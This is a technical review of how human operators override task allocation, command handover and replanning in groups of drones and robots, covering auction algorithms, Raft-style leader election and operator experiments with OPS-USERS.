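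Event-driven versions of CBBA make a missing message harder to notice. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025), vehicles broadcast in response to events instead of in every round. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that this reduces communication by 52% and allocates tasks equally well. A vehicle that receives nothing cannot tell whether the plan is unchanged or the link is down, unless the vehicles also send regular signals to confirm contact.

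When vehicles hold several tasks each, the disturbance from a pin depends on when the losing vehicle added the task to its bundle. If it added the task last, it gives up only that one. If it added the task first, it releases its whole bundle, and the rebidding can displace tasks on other vehicles too. A map shows the operator the order in which a vehicle will visit its tasks, not the order in which it added them, so two pins that look equally minor may disturb the group very differently.

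OPS-USERS avoids the problem by not letting the operator pin a task to a particular vehicle. She chooses the tasks in the plan, and the vehicles divide them among themselves. Before she sends a change, her control station runs its own copy of the planner to check whether the tasks fit, and it returns any that conflict with time or fuel limits or with higher-priority tasks. The vehicles can later swap tasks without waiting for her. This makes her orders easier to carry out, but she cannot choose the aircraft with the best camera for a task.

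### Taking a vehicle out of the plan and putting it back

A takeover removes a vehicle from the auction but leaves its bids in place. If the operator starts to steer V1, V2 and V3 still have its bid of 10 for task A on record, and neither can beat it. No vehicle would then be working on A, and V2 and V3 could not claim it. V1 therefore has to stop bidding and explicitly release its tasks.

If the operator takes over V1 to perform one of those tasks herself, however, the system should pin that task to V1, or another vehicle will go there as well. It should also pin any task she takes on that the vehicle did not hold before. If she steers V2 to A without telling the planner, V1 also continues to A and B goes unserved, as happened when the message about the pin did not arrive.

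A vehicle should keep relaying messages and reporting its position while an operator steers it. Suppose that in a network of three vehicles, V2 is the only link between V1 and V3. If the takeover switches off V2's communication software, or if the operator flies V2 behind a hill, the network splits and the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) no longer guarantees a plan without conflicts.

When the operator hands the vehicle back, its old task list is out of date. The vehicle should rejoin with an empty bundle, copy its neighbours' current records, and bid based on its present position and fuel. Suppose the operator returns V1 so far from A that its score for the task is now only 6. V2 has meanwhile finished B and would score 7 for A. If V1 reused its old bid of 10, it would win a task that V2 could do better.

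Returning a vehicle to autonomous control can disturb the group more than removing it. A returning vehicle with an empty route may outbid several busy ones, each of which then releases the task it lost and every task it added later. A one-minute takeover could thus cause two reallocations. For a short takeover, it may be better to reserve the vehicle's tasks until it returns, as long as delaying them does less harm than disrupting the other vehicles' plans twice. The designer has to estimate how long the operator will keep control, which the operator may not know.

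### How much of the plan to reopen

*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) lists tasks that appear or change during the mission among the primary difficulties for CBBA. The simplest response is to rerun the whole auction, but this discards the agreement the vehicles have already reached. At the other extreme, each vehicle can keep all its tasks and bid only on the new one, which is quick but may fail if the only vehicles with the right equipment have full bundles.

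Buckman and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the vehicles reopen only the tasks with the lowest winning bids. These are the tasks the group settled last, so the rest of the agreement stays intact. The table gives their worst-case bounds for eight vehicles in a line, where the diameter is 7. The figures show relative growth, not exact numbers of rounds.

| Method | Existing tasks reopened | Worst case grows in proportion to |
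|---|---|---|
| Keep all assignments | 0 of 80 | 7 |
| Reopen the lowest bids | 24 of 80 | 24 × 7 = 168 |
| Start again | 80 of 80 | 80 × 7 = 560 |

A designer can also calculate how many tasks to reopen from a deadline, by dividing the time available by the product of the diameter and the time for one exchange of messages. If the operator wants a new plan within two seconds, an exchange takes 0.05 seconds and the diameter is 4, the group can reopen ten tasks. With a diameter of 8, it can reopen five. The group can sometimes reduce the diameter by leaving distant vehicles out of the replanning.

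Buckman and colleagues compared the methods in 100 simulated missions with eight aircraft and 80 tasks, adding eight new tasks one at a time. A full restart took the most rounds, and keeping all assignments took the fewest. Reopening the 24 lowest bids fell in between, and its plans generally came closer to the quality of a full restart than plans that kept all assignments. A simpler variant, in which each aircraft reopened its own three lowest bids, was faster than a full restart on average but took just as long in some missions. The aircraft had spare capacity in these tests, and Buckman and colleagues expect partial replanning to have a more consistent advantage when capacity is tight.

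Buckman and colleagues' result applies to new tasks, but an operator often makes a different kind of change. Their method is fast because vehicles release only the tasks at the end of their bundles. They warn that if vehicles release tasks in any other order, the bids may no longer decline and the group may never agree. An operator chooses which task to pin or cancel for her own reasons, and it may well be the first in a vehicle's bundle. The vehicle then has to release everything after it, so changing one task may bring the group close to a complete restart. They also leave the loss and addition of vehicles to future work, so their bounds do not cover an operator taking over a vehicle or returning it to the group.

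The closest test of a takeover comes from research on robot failures. *GLocal* (Frasheri, Miloradović et al., 2020) simulated ten robots with 50 to 150 tasks and up to three failures. The first robot to detect a failure asked the others to take over each of the failed robot's tasks. Each task went to the nearest robot with the right equipment, measured from the robot's position or from any task it already held. If no robot could take even one of the tasks, the robots called a central planner, which reallocated all the unfinished work.

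This local repair was enough in 67–88% of cases. The median mission was also shorter than when the central planner handled every failure, but the simulation's setup favoured local repair. The clock stopped while the robots negotiated with one another and kept running while they waited idle for the central planner. The robots also had unlimited radio range. Even so, some tasks were done twice because a robot that finished a task just as it failed could not report it. None of the failed robots came back, so the experiment provides no evidence about handing a vehicle back to the group.

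### Changing plans that have rules about order

The auctions treat tasks as separate items, but many missions have rules about order, such as rescuing casualties before putting out a fire. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. A planner that uses it can check whether the mission can still be finished within the rules after an operator changes the plan.

*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for large fleets that divides the robots into teams and assigns tasks to each team. The robots in a team then coordinate the details among themselves. During execution, the operator can add a mission, cancel one, change its deadline or priority, or reassign particular robots. She can also lock a robot to a mission or forbid it from joining one. The planner treats both instructions as constraints that every plan must satisfy, so no bid can override them.

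It does not interrupt a task that is under way, however. In one simulation, the operator raised a task's priority while the team that might have performed it was busy with a search. That team kept searching, and the planner formed a new team from robots that had just become free. The rule prevents half-finished work, but it weakens the override. In the flooded valley, aircraft 3 would finish searching its current sector before leaving for the village. The simulated tasks took an average of 37 seconds from release to completion, so the delay there was short, but a real search sector could take much longer.

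The planner also does not choose between contradictory orders. At one point the operator gave one task a higher priority and assigned ten robots to another, which left too few robots of the right type for the first. The system displayed the conflict and prompted her to select an order, and she kept the higher priority. This leaves the decision to her, but replanning has to wait for her answer.

The main simulation had 80 robots, 32 tasks and 482 smaller subtasks. It lasted 180 seconds and included 12 replannings, which took 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 at most. The planner is this fast because it plans only six tasks ahead. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues also had it plan all known tasks at once. Replanning then took 53 seconds on average and almost seven minutes at worst, yet the total response time fell only from 184 to 182 seconds. Planning one task per team at a time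 was the fastest to compute, but the total response time rose to 326 seconds. As in the simulations by Buckman and colleagues, reopening part of the plan gave most of the benefit of reopening all of it.

Wang and colleagues did not run the same mission with and without the operator's orders, so their results show how quickly the planner adapts to a change but not how much the change harms the fleet's performance. They also tested one team task with random message delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds. Its duration rose from 31.0 to 41.2 seconds, an increase of about a third that they describe as slight. The robots also ended up with very different assignments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that coordination fails if the network splits, and they leave better models of intermittent links to further work.

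*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines such rules with a large language model. Temporal logic determines which task orders the mission permits. The language model breaks each task into steps, such as fetching water and then spraying a fire, and an optimiser assigns the steps to robots.

The operator can intervene at more points than in HECTOR. She can correct the labels on what the robots' cameras have identified, revise the language model's steps by text or voice, drag a task to a different robot, draw an area to explore, or steer a robot herself. The mission rules still determine the order in which tasks may be done, and a monitor tracks whether the mission can still be completed. A wrong label can be more harmful than a wrong assignment, because the software will build a valid plan for the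 wrong situation. The operator can fix this by correcting the label, but not by pinning the mistaken task to another robot.

When Chen and colleagues removed human checking in their tests, the score for plan quality, which measures agreement with experts' plans, fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. Planning time also fell, from 15.2 to 2.5 seconds, but in these missions the checking was clearly worth the longer wait. The benefit probably depends on the language model, since plan quality ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 across the models they tried, and a stronger model leaves the operator fewer mistakes to correct.

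In an 11-minute simulation by Chen and colleagues, one person supervising 40 robots made 140 inputs, or one every 4.7 seconds. They describe this involvement as sparse, but it leaves the operator little time to consider whether a plan is right. In a study with 18 volunteers, the system cut non-experts' planning time from 101 to 48 seconds compared with planning entirely by hand, which is a weak baseline for this many robots.

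The team also ran a trial with eight robots and three operators in a model industrial plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks in ten minutes, with about 50 operator inputs. They shared one local wireless network, and a motion-capture system helped them determine their positions. Chen and colleagues state that their method assumes continuous communication, which disasters often disrupt. The trial therefore supports the planning method but provides little evidence about what happens when a correction reaches only some of the robots.

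### Orders that the software may refuse

HECTOR rejects orders that contradict one another, and OPS-USERS returns tasks that do not fit. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting a drone refuse an order that is clear and feasible but appears dangerous. The model covers an operator who directs a single drone by voice, gesture or on-screen buttons.

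The drone treats each order as a request for a small movement, for example at most one metre sideways or half a metre up. It first checks its confidence in its interpretation of the order. It then predicts its path and checks its distance from the ground, obstacles and other drones, and its own speed and movement limits. The path must also stay within a set distance, such as five metres, of a reference point that moves after each order. The drone shortens an unsafe path until it is safe, or rejects the order if no safe version exists. It continues these checks during the movement and stops to hover if a danger appears.

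If such a drone detected the cable across the approach to the village, it would stop before reaching it, even if the operator had ordered it to continue. She also never has full control, because the movements are short and bounded, so this is a form of override rather than a takeover.

An operator who needs the software's permission arguably cannot overrule it, but Nelson and colleagues reply that obeying her directly is also dangerous. She may have a poor view, lose track of where the drone is, get distracted or act recklessly, and her order could fly the drone into a hillside, another drone or herself. The software may also misunderstand a spoken word or a gesture, so the order it refuses may not be the one she gave. They keep the safety checks separate from the recognition of orders so that safety does not depend on perfect recognition.

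The reply is convincing when the drone has better information than the operator, as it does about the cable, but weaker when she intervenes because the drone's information is wrong. If its terrain map shows a hill in the wrong place, the safety check uses the same map and may reject the order that would correct the error. The drone also rejects or limits movements when its own position is uncertain or its information about nearby drones is too old. An operator who sees a drone drifting towards a wall because of a GPS error could therefore find that it blocks her command to back away. The model describes no way for her to override the block.

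A designer could meet part of the objection by exempting some orders from the checks. A stop command is the best candidate for drones that can hover, because they already respond to danger by hovering. An order to move away from an obstacle is harder to exempt, since the drone might hit something else. The drone could show the operator why it refused such an order and let her confirm it, but this takes time, and she may learn to confirm every warning without reading it.

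Nelson and colleagues tested a prototype with a simulated drone in a laboratory. When they placed obstacles in its way, the drone stopped or shortened its movements as intended. They used close-range gestures in ideal conditions and have not yet accounted for wind, GPS drift or communication delays. They also do not report how often the drone refused an order that would have been safe, so a designer cannot weigh the collisions the checks prevent against the justified overrides they block.

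## Passing the command role from one vehicle to another

Vehicles that allocate tasks by bidding don't need a commander, but many groups have one. The command role is the temporary job of issuing plans to the group and relaying the operator's orders. Either a vehicle or a control station can hold it. The role gives the operator a single place to send an override. But losing the vehicle that holds it can cut the operator off from all the others, so the group needs a reliable way to pass the role on.

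### Why one vehicle commands

The most common reason for choosing a vehicle as leader is its radio or its battery. In *A Networked Swarm Model for UAV Deployment* (2016), which covers drones that survey forests, the designer picks the leader in advance if one drone has more energy or better communications, and the swarm can change leaders in flight. *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (Siham and Ali, 2025) presents a design for a group of drones that read electricity meters. Only the leader communicates with the control centre, over a mobile-phone network, and the other drones reach the leader by short-range radio. The leader passes on instructions, monitors the others' batteries and reassigns the work of any drone that fails. Computing power can also matter, since planning for a whole group takes more calculation than following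 a plan.

*Design of a Formation Control System to Assist Human Operators* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests passing the lead between vehicles according to their position. An operator steered one of three small indoor blimps, and the other two followed it by camera. Blimps turn clumsily, so followers tend to lose sight of the leader in a sharp turn. The operator could therefore pass the lead to whichever blimp was better placed for the turn. The formation stayed intact through two sharp turns in all three runs with switching, but in only one of three runs without it. If switching made no difference, a result this favourable would still occur one time in five. Better evidence comes from the error in the formation's shape, based on the area of the triangle between the blimps, which was 0.14 to 0.28 with switching and 2.06 to 2.56 without.

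*Long-term area coverage and radio relay positioning using swarms of UAVs* (2018) describes a "master" drone that needs no special equipment, so the swarm can change masters during flight without consequences. If one drone is busy with a secondary task, it becomes the master and the others rearrange themselves around it.

Changing commanders is riskier when the commander holds the operator's decisions. It has the current plan with any pinned tasks, the overrides it has accepted but not yet delivered, and her approvals with their expiry times. Suppose the operator allows an aircraft to drop a life raft at the village within the next three minutes, and the command role then changes hands. If the new commander receives the approval without its expiry time, the raft may fall ten minutes later, when a rescue boat is underneath. If it doesn't receive the approval at all, the aircraft waits for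 permission that the operator thinks she has given.

### A planned handover

Most of the rules for passing on such information safely come from distributed computing, where groups of servers also need a leader. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a widely used method for keeping identical copies of a list of commands, or log, on several machines. For a group of vehicles, the log would contain every plan, override and approval in order.

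A handover begins with the choice of a successor, the step that vehicle designers have covered best. In Siham and Ali's system, the operator names a backup leader before take-off. The leader monitors its own battery and temperature and hands over early if it predicts a failure. In the blimp experiment, the operator chose the successor in flight. The software checked whether the old and new leaders could see each other. If they could not, it displayed an error until the operator turned the old leader to face the new one. The third blimp then searched for the new leader by itself.

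The old commander then has to copy its log to the successor. In Raft, most of the log has already been copied, because the leader sends each command to all the other machines as the command arrives. A command becomes final, or "committed", once a majority of the machines have stored it, which in a group of five means the leader and two others.

The successor then acknowledges the copy. Each Raft message identifies the entry before the new one, and a machine that lacks that entry rejects the message. The leader goes back through its log until it finds where the two copies match, and resends everything after that point. An acknowledgement therefore confirms the whole log through the new entry, so no approval can be missing from the middle.

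Raft numbers each period of leadership, called a term, and every message carries its term number. The successor must win the votes of a majority of machines to take command under a new, higher number. Machines reject any message with a lower number than the highest they have seen, so a delayed order from the old commander has no effect.

Finally, the old commander stands down when it receives a message with the higher number. The procedure for planned transfers comes from Ongaro's dissertation, *Consensus* (2014). In a developer discussion, *Leadership transfer & protecting against disruptive servers*, Osipov (2021) wrote that the old leader keeps the role until the successor has won, and cancels the transfer if this takes too long. Osipov suggested that the old leader could instead stand down as soon as it had signalled the successor to start. Another developer replied that the successor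 might fail, leaving the group without a leader.

Osipov also found a conflict between two of Raft's rules. Machines ignore calls for an election while they hear from a working leader, so they would not vote for the successor that the leader had just chosen. The developers solved this by having the successor mark the election as ordered by the leader. The group also briefly stops accepting new commands during the transfer. A control station would have to show the operator that her order was waiting, or she might assume that the group had received it.

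Neither vehicle design specifies how pending overrides would reach the new leader. Siham and Ali keep a backup on standby with all the leader's capabilities, but they don't mention a vote or term number when they describe failures. The blimps need neither, because a single computer on the ground coordinates every switch. Research on consensus methods and research on multi-vehicle systems have begun to overlap. *SwarmRaft* (2025), for example, applies consensus methods to drones that have poor satellite navigation.

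The log should store an approval's expiry as a clock time. If it stored a countdown that each new commander restarted, every handover would extend the approval. This precaution is not part of Raft, and it requires the vehicles' clocks to agree. Raft itself was designed so that faulty clocks can delay the group but never corrupt the log.

### When the commander disappears

A commander that crashes cannot hand over its role, so the other machines have to elect a replacement. In Raft, the leader sends regular signals called heartbeats. A machine that receives no heartbeat within a set time, the election timeout, raises the term number, votes for itself and requests votes from the others. Each machine votes once per term and rejects any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Since a committed command is stored on a majority of the machines and a candidate needs votes from a majority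 to win, at least one voter has the command, and a candidate without it cannot win.

This protects an override only after it is committed. If the commander in a group of five aircraft crashes when only one other aircraft has stored the operator's order, the other three can elect a commander that never received it. The control station should therefore not confirm an order until three aircraft have stored it. The order is then safe from loss, but the aircraft whose tasks it changes may not have received it yet.

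Elections can fail if several machines try to become leader at once. *ESCAPE to Precaution against Leader Failures* (2022) gives an example with five servers, in which the leader crashes, two others call elections at almost the same time, and neither gets the three votes it needs. Raft reduces this risk by giving each machine a random timeout. When Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of five servers, elections without randomness consistently took more than ten seconds. With timeouts spread over five milliseconds, the median time without a leader was 287 milliseconds. With a spread of 50 milliseconds, the longest time without a leader in 1,000 trials was 513 milliseconds.

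Those servers exchanged a round of messages in about 15 milliseconds, but aircraft radios may be much slower. Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend a timeout about ten times as long as one round. If a round takes 200 milliseconds, the timeout should be about two seconds. An aircraft flying at 17.5 metres per second covers 35 metres in that time. That delay hardly matters in a search, but it could matter if the operator is trying to stop two aircraft from colliding. But a shorter timeout would cause unnecessary elections whenever the commander passed behind a hill.

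The winner may also have no link to the operator's control station. *D-CAST* (2024) points out that over wireless links, Raft tends to elect the candidate with the fastest and most reliable connections, because machines vote for the first candidate they hear from. Those connections are to the other vehicles. A designer could rank the candidates by their link to the operator, but Ongaro and Ousterhout tried ranking servers and abandoned the method after fixing it several times and finding a new problem after each fix. A low-ranked server had to wait in case a better one was still working, and it could disrupt the election if it became a candidate too early.

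Siham and Ali avoid elections by having the backup take over immediately if the leader crashes or loses communication. This is fast, but a leader that has lost contact with the backup may still be flying and giving orders to other drones. If so, the group has a split-brain fault, in which two vehicles act as commander.

When a coordinator goes silent, the other machines cannot tell whether it has failed or is only out of contact. They may have no coordinator if they wait, or two if they elect a new one. Garcia-Molina (1982) showed in *Elections in a Distributed Computing System* that no election method can rule out both outcomes unless messages always arrive within a known time and machines never pause. His Bully Algorithm, which gives the role to the highest-ranked working machine, relies on both conditions. Raft makes the weaker guarantee that no two leaders have the same term number.

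### Five aircraft, divided three and two

Suppose the search of the flooded valley now has five aircraft, and aircraft 1 holds the command role for term 7. A ridge cuts the group in two, with aircraft 1 and 2 on the operator's side and aircraft 3, 4 and 5 beyond it. The three elect aircraft 4 as commander for term 8. Aircraft 1 has received no message about the election and still acts as commander, but it can no longer get the third copy it needs to commit an order. The operator hears about the people on the village roof and orders aircraft 2 to go there. Her order reaches aircraft 2, but under a strict majority rule it never becomes final.

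The designer has to decide in advance whether the pair should obey the operator, hold their positions, or continue the last approved plan. Raft's rules lead to the third option, because a machine carries out only committed commands, and an aircraft with no new commands keeps flying the old plan.

The table compares the choices using invented numbers. Each aircraft has two sectors left to search, each sector takes 10 minutes, and the split lasts 20 minutes. The three aircraft might leave the pair's four sectors alone, or assume the pair has crashed and search those sectors first.

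| What the pair does | Sectors searched if the three leave the pair's sectors alone | Sectors searched if the three take them over | Does an aircraft visit the village? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Holds | 6 | 6 | No |
| Continues the approved plan | 10 | 6 | No |

Obeying delays two of the ten sectors if the three keep to their own work. It delays none if the three have taken over the pair's sectors, because aircraft 2 would only have repeated a search. Holding is never better than continuing in this example. It makes sense mainly when movement is dangerous, such as when the three may be flying new routes through the same airspace, or when the approvals behind the old plan have expired.

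The pair should probably obey orders that affect only themselves and otherwise continue the approved plan until its approvals run out. The majority rule exists to stop two vehicles from issuing conflicting plans to the group, and an operator's order for aircraft 2 to change course doesn't require a new plan for the other three aircraft. But the operator should not be able to reassign those three aircraft's work through aircraft 1, because they would not receive the change. Garcia-Molina proposed a similar division for computers, in which each isolated group may have its own coordinator and do ordinary work, but only a group with a majority may perform operations that would conflict if two groups did them at once.

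A designer could also give the control station two votes, making seven in total and four a majority. The pair and the station would together have four votes and could choose the commander, while the other three aircraft would be one vote short. If all five aircraft lost contact with the station, they could still elect a commander with their five votes. The drawback is that in the valley, the three aircraft would have no commander during the split, although they are the larger part of the group.

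Reconnecting the group can also erase an order that an aircraft has already acted on. When aircraft 1 receives a message from aircraft 4 under term 8, it gives up command, and the log of aircraft 4 overwrites any entries that aircraft 1 failed to commit. This works well for servers, which have not acted on those entries. But aircraft 2 is already over the village, and the order that sent it there is no longer in the log, so the planner may send it back to its old sector. Garcia-Molina suggested that each group keep a history of its members and coordinators so that a later coordinator can find and settle conflicting work. With such a history, aircraft 4 could keep the operator's order in force and ask her to confirm it.

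If the ridge had instead left the commander in the group of three vehicles, the other two would keep calling elections they could not win, each under a higher term number. Raft requires a commander to stand down when it sees a higher term number, so the pair's return would force an unnecessary election and briefly leave the whole group without a commander. If the three had committed new orders during the split, neither vehicle in the pair could win that election.

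### Overriding a drone's choice of replacement

A vehicle may also have to pass on a task mid-mission, and the operator may disagree with the choice of replacement. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* describes such a case for DroneResponse, a system its developers are designing with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. A drone called UAV-1 is tracking a person in a river when its battery runs low. By default it will fly home, but it first requests a replacement from the other drones, which select one from among themselves based on their locations.

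In the study's scenario, UAV-1 begins searching for a replacement, and the operator intervenes before the search ends. She assigns the tracking task to UAV-2 and simultaneously suspends the search, after which UAV-2 must start tracking. Without the suspension, the drones might also choose UAV-3, and two drones would leave their sectors to follow one person.

The operator can also control the choice in advance. Each role has permissions, and a drone checks whether the operator has allowed it to select a replacement automatically. She can change these permissions during the mission. The study treats leader election the same way, as a decision that the drones make themselves and record a reason for. An operator could therefore let the group elect its own commander in open country but make the choice herself near a ridge.

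The study also covers a case with no replacement, which came from discussions with the US Navy about people who fall overboard. If no other drone or rescue crew is nearby, the drone stays instead of flying home, and when its battery runs out, it lands on the water to act as a beacon. The operator can order it to return instead.

The developers had modelled these interactions but not yet built them into the flying system, so the study shows what designers need to specify, but not how well the override works. One difficulty for an implementation is timing. If the other drones have already picked UAV-3 when the operator's order arrives, UAV-3 has to receive a cancellation. UAV-1 should also keep the person in view until UAV-2 confirms that it can see them, if UAV-1's battery lasts that long.

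### Central, distributed and mixed command

Handover would matter less if the group didn't depend on a commander. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, of the German Aerospace Center, rated central control, distributed control and a mixture of the two on six criteria. In the mixture, a central authority makes mission-level decisions and the vehicles handle the details.

| Type of control | Rated high | Rated medium | Rated low |
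|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Human integration, predictability, efficiency, adaptability | Communication robustness, fault tolerance | None |
| Distributed | Communication robustness, fault tolerance | Efficiency | Human integration, predictability, adaptability |
| Mixed | Communication robustness, fault tolerance, efficiency, adaptability | Predictability | Human integration |

In the paper's table, central control gets only a medium rating for fault tolerance and communication robustness, even with backup command nodes and a mesh network, which gives messages several possible paths. Both alternatives get a high rating, which contradicts the abstract's claim that central control with these additions outperforms them on every metric. Central and mixed control each have four high ratings, so the choice between them depends on how much weight the designer gives to human integration and predictability.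 The body of the paper comes close to this conclusion when it describes a trade-off between robustness and ease of human control.

The ratings are also qualitative. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich base them on trends in earlier comparisons and case analyses, and report no measurements of their own. Some of the differences in ratings may come from how they define the categories. To strengthen central control, they recommend delegating some decisions and letting vehicles act on their own within broad limits, which makes central control resemble the mixed design. They also recommend automatic failover to a backup command node, but don't explain how the group would prevent two nodes from commanding at once.

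Their low rating for the adaptability of distributed control assumes that changing the group's behaviour means changing the local rules in every vehicle. This is true of a swarm that moves like a flock of birds, but vehicles that bid for tasks can adopt a new plan without new rules. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, keeps these apart. He distinguishes four models:

- **Centralised control**, in which one planner gives every vehicle its tasks.
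- **Hierarchical control**, in which squad leaders direct small groups and report to a higher level.
- **Consensus**, in which vehicles vote or hold auctions.
- **Emergent coordination**, in which each vehicle reacts to the others or to changes in its surroundings.

Scharre, a former US Army infantryman then at the Center for a New American Security think tank, argues that detailed central plans can fail in a fast-changing battle even when communications are good. Vehicles that decide locally react sooner and keep working when an enemy jams their link to headquarters. The enemy also has no single controller to destroy or hijack. He compares these vehicles to the Allied paratroopers who were scattered over Normandy in 1944. The scattering ruined their detailed plans but made the small groups very hard for the Germans to counter.

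Scharre acknowledges that a fully decentralised swarm is harder to predict and may need several rounds to find the best solution. This makes overriding harder, because an operator can't tell whether to intervene unless she can foresee what the swarm will do. Scharre argues from military experience and early research, and doesn't test the four models against one another. His essay still exposes a weakness in the case for central control, which is strongest when the operator can reach the commanding aircraft and that aircraft can reach the group. In the divided valley, at least one of those links is missing no matter which aircraft is in command.

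Scharre suggests that a swarm should use central control when it has enough bandwidth and let the vehicles decide when it does not. The model could also vary with the type of decision, so that aircraft avoid each other by reacting locally while a person approves any use of force. *Concepts for Autonomous Command and Control* (Escobar and McDonnell, 2008), a paper from a US Navy laboratory, had proposed that vehicles select their own command structure automatically. The choice between a centralised, localised and distributed layout could depend on the number of vehicles, the bandwidth between them and the complexity of the mission. The paper leaves open which factors matter most and at what values the group should switch.

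Changing the control structure needs the same care as changing the commander. If aircraft 1 rates the link as good enough for central control and aircraft 2 does not, aircraft 1 waits for orders while aircraft 2 bids for tasks, including some that the commander may have given to others. The group could prevent this by recording the control structure in the log and changing it only when a majority has stored the change. But a group usually abandons central control because its links are failing, and by then it may be unable to assemble a majority. The operator would therefore have to approve the fallback before the mission, including how long a vehicle should wait without contact before deciding for itself.

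## Experiments with operators who approve and change plans

The formal models take the speed and quality of the operator's decisions as inputs, so these have to be measured. The longest series of experiments that measures them used OPS-USERS, the system in which the operator chooses the tasks and the vehicles divide them among themselves. Cummings and colleagues designed OPS-USERS for a soldier who controls several vehicles from a laptop while on the move.

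### The test system

The operator supervises four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search a map for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. When a vehicle finds a target, the operator labels it hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a priority. She must also approve every missile launch. She receives orders and questions from a simulated command centre through a chat window.

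The vehicles' planning software runs once per second, but the list of tasks they bid on changes only when the operator approves a new list. If the planner finds a list that it predicts will score at least 10% better, a button on her map flashes green. The button opens a screen that compares the current plan, the planner's proposal and a working copy that she can edit. She can drag an unassigned task into the working copy to test whether it fits, and the planner either adds it or returns it. She then accepts the proposal, accepts her own version or keeps the current plan. She can also mark an area of the map and create a search task there, which forces the vehicles to rearrange their work.

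In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator is in the loop for the task list but not for how it is divided among the vehicles, and she cannot directly stop them from swapping tasks. If she ignores a proposal, the vehicles continue with the last list she approved and spend any spare time searching or circling.

The operator's search tasks are useful because the planner looks only a short way ahead. The number of possible search paths grows exponentially with their length, so each vehicle plans just four waypoints at a time to keep up with the one-second cycle. A vehicle may therefore search its own surroundings thoroughly but neglect a distant corner of the map, which a person can quickly notice.

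### What the operators added

Cummings and colleagues trained 31 people for about half an hour and gave each three ten-minute sessions. The planner could produce an improved plan about every ten seconds, but the experimenters held the plans back and prompted the operator every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. For comparison, one obedient operator completed 27 sessions. This operator accepted every proposal, generally within half a second, and never added a search task.

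The published comparison covers nine of the 31 participants, who responded to the prompts as instructed and changed about 30% of the proposed plans.

| Measure | Nine collaborating operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Targets found | At least 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
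| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable gain over the planner, which managed 79–99% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference (p = 0.97) |

The last task follows fixed rules. Once the operator labels a target hostile, the armed drone shadows it until she orders the launch, so changing the plan can improve little. Tracking requires quickly calculating where several targets and vehicles will be, which a person can't do in her head.

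The collaborating operators searched about as much area at 120 seconds as at 45, while the obedient operator's vehicles searched more as the interval grew. Cummings and colleagues suggest that new tracking and attack tasks had to wait longer for approval, which left the vehicles more time to search. The extra searching did not close the gap in targets found, however. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people were better at judging when to search an area again and when to abandon a plan that was going badly.

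The nine operators spent an average of 44% of their time on tasks other than monitoring, a measure called utilisation. Earlier research had found that performance can fall sharply when utilisation exceeds 70%, so they appear to have had spare capacity. But utilisation excludes the time they spent watching the map, so they were not idle for the other 56%.

### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison includes only nine of the 31 participants (29%). Cummings and colleagues grouped people by whether they followed the prompts, not by their scores, but these nine also performed significantly better than the other 22. They played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, which is a concern because the system is intended for soldiers.

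If the nine found 50% more targets than the obedient operator, the average for all 31 would still be higher than the obedient operator's result unless the other 22 found at least 20% fewer. If the nine found only 20% more, a shortfall of 8% among the other 22 would cancel the advantage. The paper doesn't compare the 22 with the obedient operator, but warns that people who refuse to work with the planner can make the whole system perform worse.

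The obedient operator also differed from the nine in two ways, accepting every proposal and adding no search tasks. All of the improvement could have come from the search tasks and none from editing the proposals. A third condition, in which people could add search tasks but had to accept every proposal, would have separated the two effects.

The statistics also make the results look more certain than they are. The reported degrees of freedom match an analysis that treats all 27 sessions as independent, although nine people completed three sessions each. The difference in targets found is probably too large to be chance, but nine people are a small sample for estimating its size.

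The experiment is good evidence that a willing operator can help a short-sighted planner search for hidden targets, but it provides little evidence about the average operator. It did not test sending a particular vehicle to a task, which OPS-USERS does not allow, or overrides in response to a breakdown, because the simulated vehicles never failed.

### How often to ask

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, analysed prompting rates in the same experiment, so their results are not independent confirmation. They found that rapid replanning can raise workload and lower the performance of the whole system, as it did for people who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative. Among the nine collaborators, by contrast, utilisation did not differ significantly between the three prompting intervals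 (p = 0.08). The harm from frequent prompts thus seems to depend on how well the operator and the planner work together.

A follow-up experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), let operators set the rate with a dial added to OPS-USERS. The dial could be set anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or switched off. Each of 29 operators completed three 15-minute sessions, one starting with the dial at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120. Sixteen operators had used the system in an earlier experiment, and the other 13 had used it in a practice session just beforehand.

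| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median interval over the session | Mean interval over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 12 of 29 | 30 s | 65 s |
| 45 s | 13 of 29 | 45 s | 70 s |
| 120 s | 8 of 29 | 93 s | 102 s |

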